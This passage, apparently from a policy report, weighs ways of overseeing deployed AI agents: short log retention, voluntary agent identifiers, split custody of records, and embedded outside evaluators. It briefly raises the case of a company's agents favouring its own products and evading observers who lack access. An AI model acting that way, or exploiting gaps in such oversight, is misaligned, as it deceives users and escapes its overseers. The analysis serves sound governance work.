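Deciding which data an agent needs is also hard. Under European data protection law, organisations should use only the personal data necessary for defined purposes. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent may collect data long after its launch, for purposes nobody specified in advance. For example, scheduling a medical appointment may require someone's medical history but not their finances. A fixed list of permitted data could therefore be too broad for some tasks and too narrow for others.

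**Keeping records briefly** is a compromise. With 30 days of logs, a provider can investigate last week's attack but not a slow change over a year. Customers also need to know that the provider will delete the logs as promised, and the OpenAI case showed that a court can suspend that promise. When the preservation order became public, Willison (2025) thought paying API customers might move to competitors the order didn't cover. Moving would protect them only until a court issued a similar order against their new provider.

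Voluntary standards let people decide whether to make their agents visible. Chan and colleagues suggest trying them before writing binding rules. Governments could encourage adoption by taking it into account when a deployer is liable for harm. They could also require identifiers only for risky tools, such as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, or require more of businesses than of individuals.

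Voluntary identifiers could cover ordinary commerce well but very little crime. If 60% of honest deployers used them but only 5% of malicious ones did, investigators could use them to trace at most 5% of malicious deployers. Requiring identifiers for high-risk tools would improve coverage where the most serious harm is possible, but it wouldn't help with harm that agents can cause through ordinary websites.

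**Splitting custody** means no single party can open all the records. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. An outside adjudicator could also require an investigator to show a compelling need before seeing identifiable records.

How much coverage is lost depends on what the investigator can do before asking for names. From totals alone, an investigator might see that thousands of shopping agents had switched insurers on the same day. To find a payment ring, the investigator would need records of individual payments with a consistent code for each agent. Warning the deployers would require their names. A system could therefore release detail in stages, though each stage would add delay.

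Split custody becomes less practical as the number of custodians grows. If a search needs five companies' records and each company independently agrees 80% of the time, all five will agree only 33% of the time. A court could compel them, but probably too late to stop a cascade. Removing identifying details can also damage the evidence. In the copyright case, according to Сизов, the sample of 20 million conversations was allegedly so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable.

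**Embedded evaluators** would watch the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. With access to internal systems, these evaluators could observe agents used only inside a company, which no other observer covers. If their remit allowed it, they could also check whether staff read customers' logs or whether a company's agents favour its own products.

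The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion showed what this kind of access can achieve, but the three researchers depended on OpenAI for data and computing credit. Evaluators who can't demand records from a company or publish without its approval may see only what it chooses to show them.

Unlike the other remedies, embedded evaluators increase coverage, so they also let more people read sensitive records. The evaluators could work from summaries and open individual conversations only when they had a specific reason. Even with full access, evaluators at two laboratories would see a self-hosted agent like B only in its dealings with those laboratories' customers, and they could not see what a cloud host, payment network or marketplace does with its own records.
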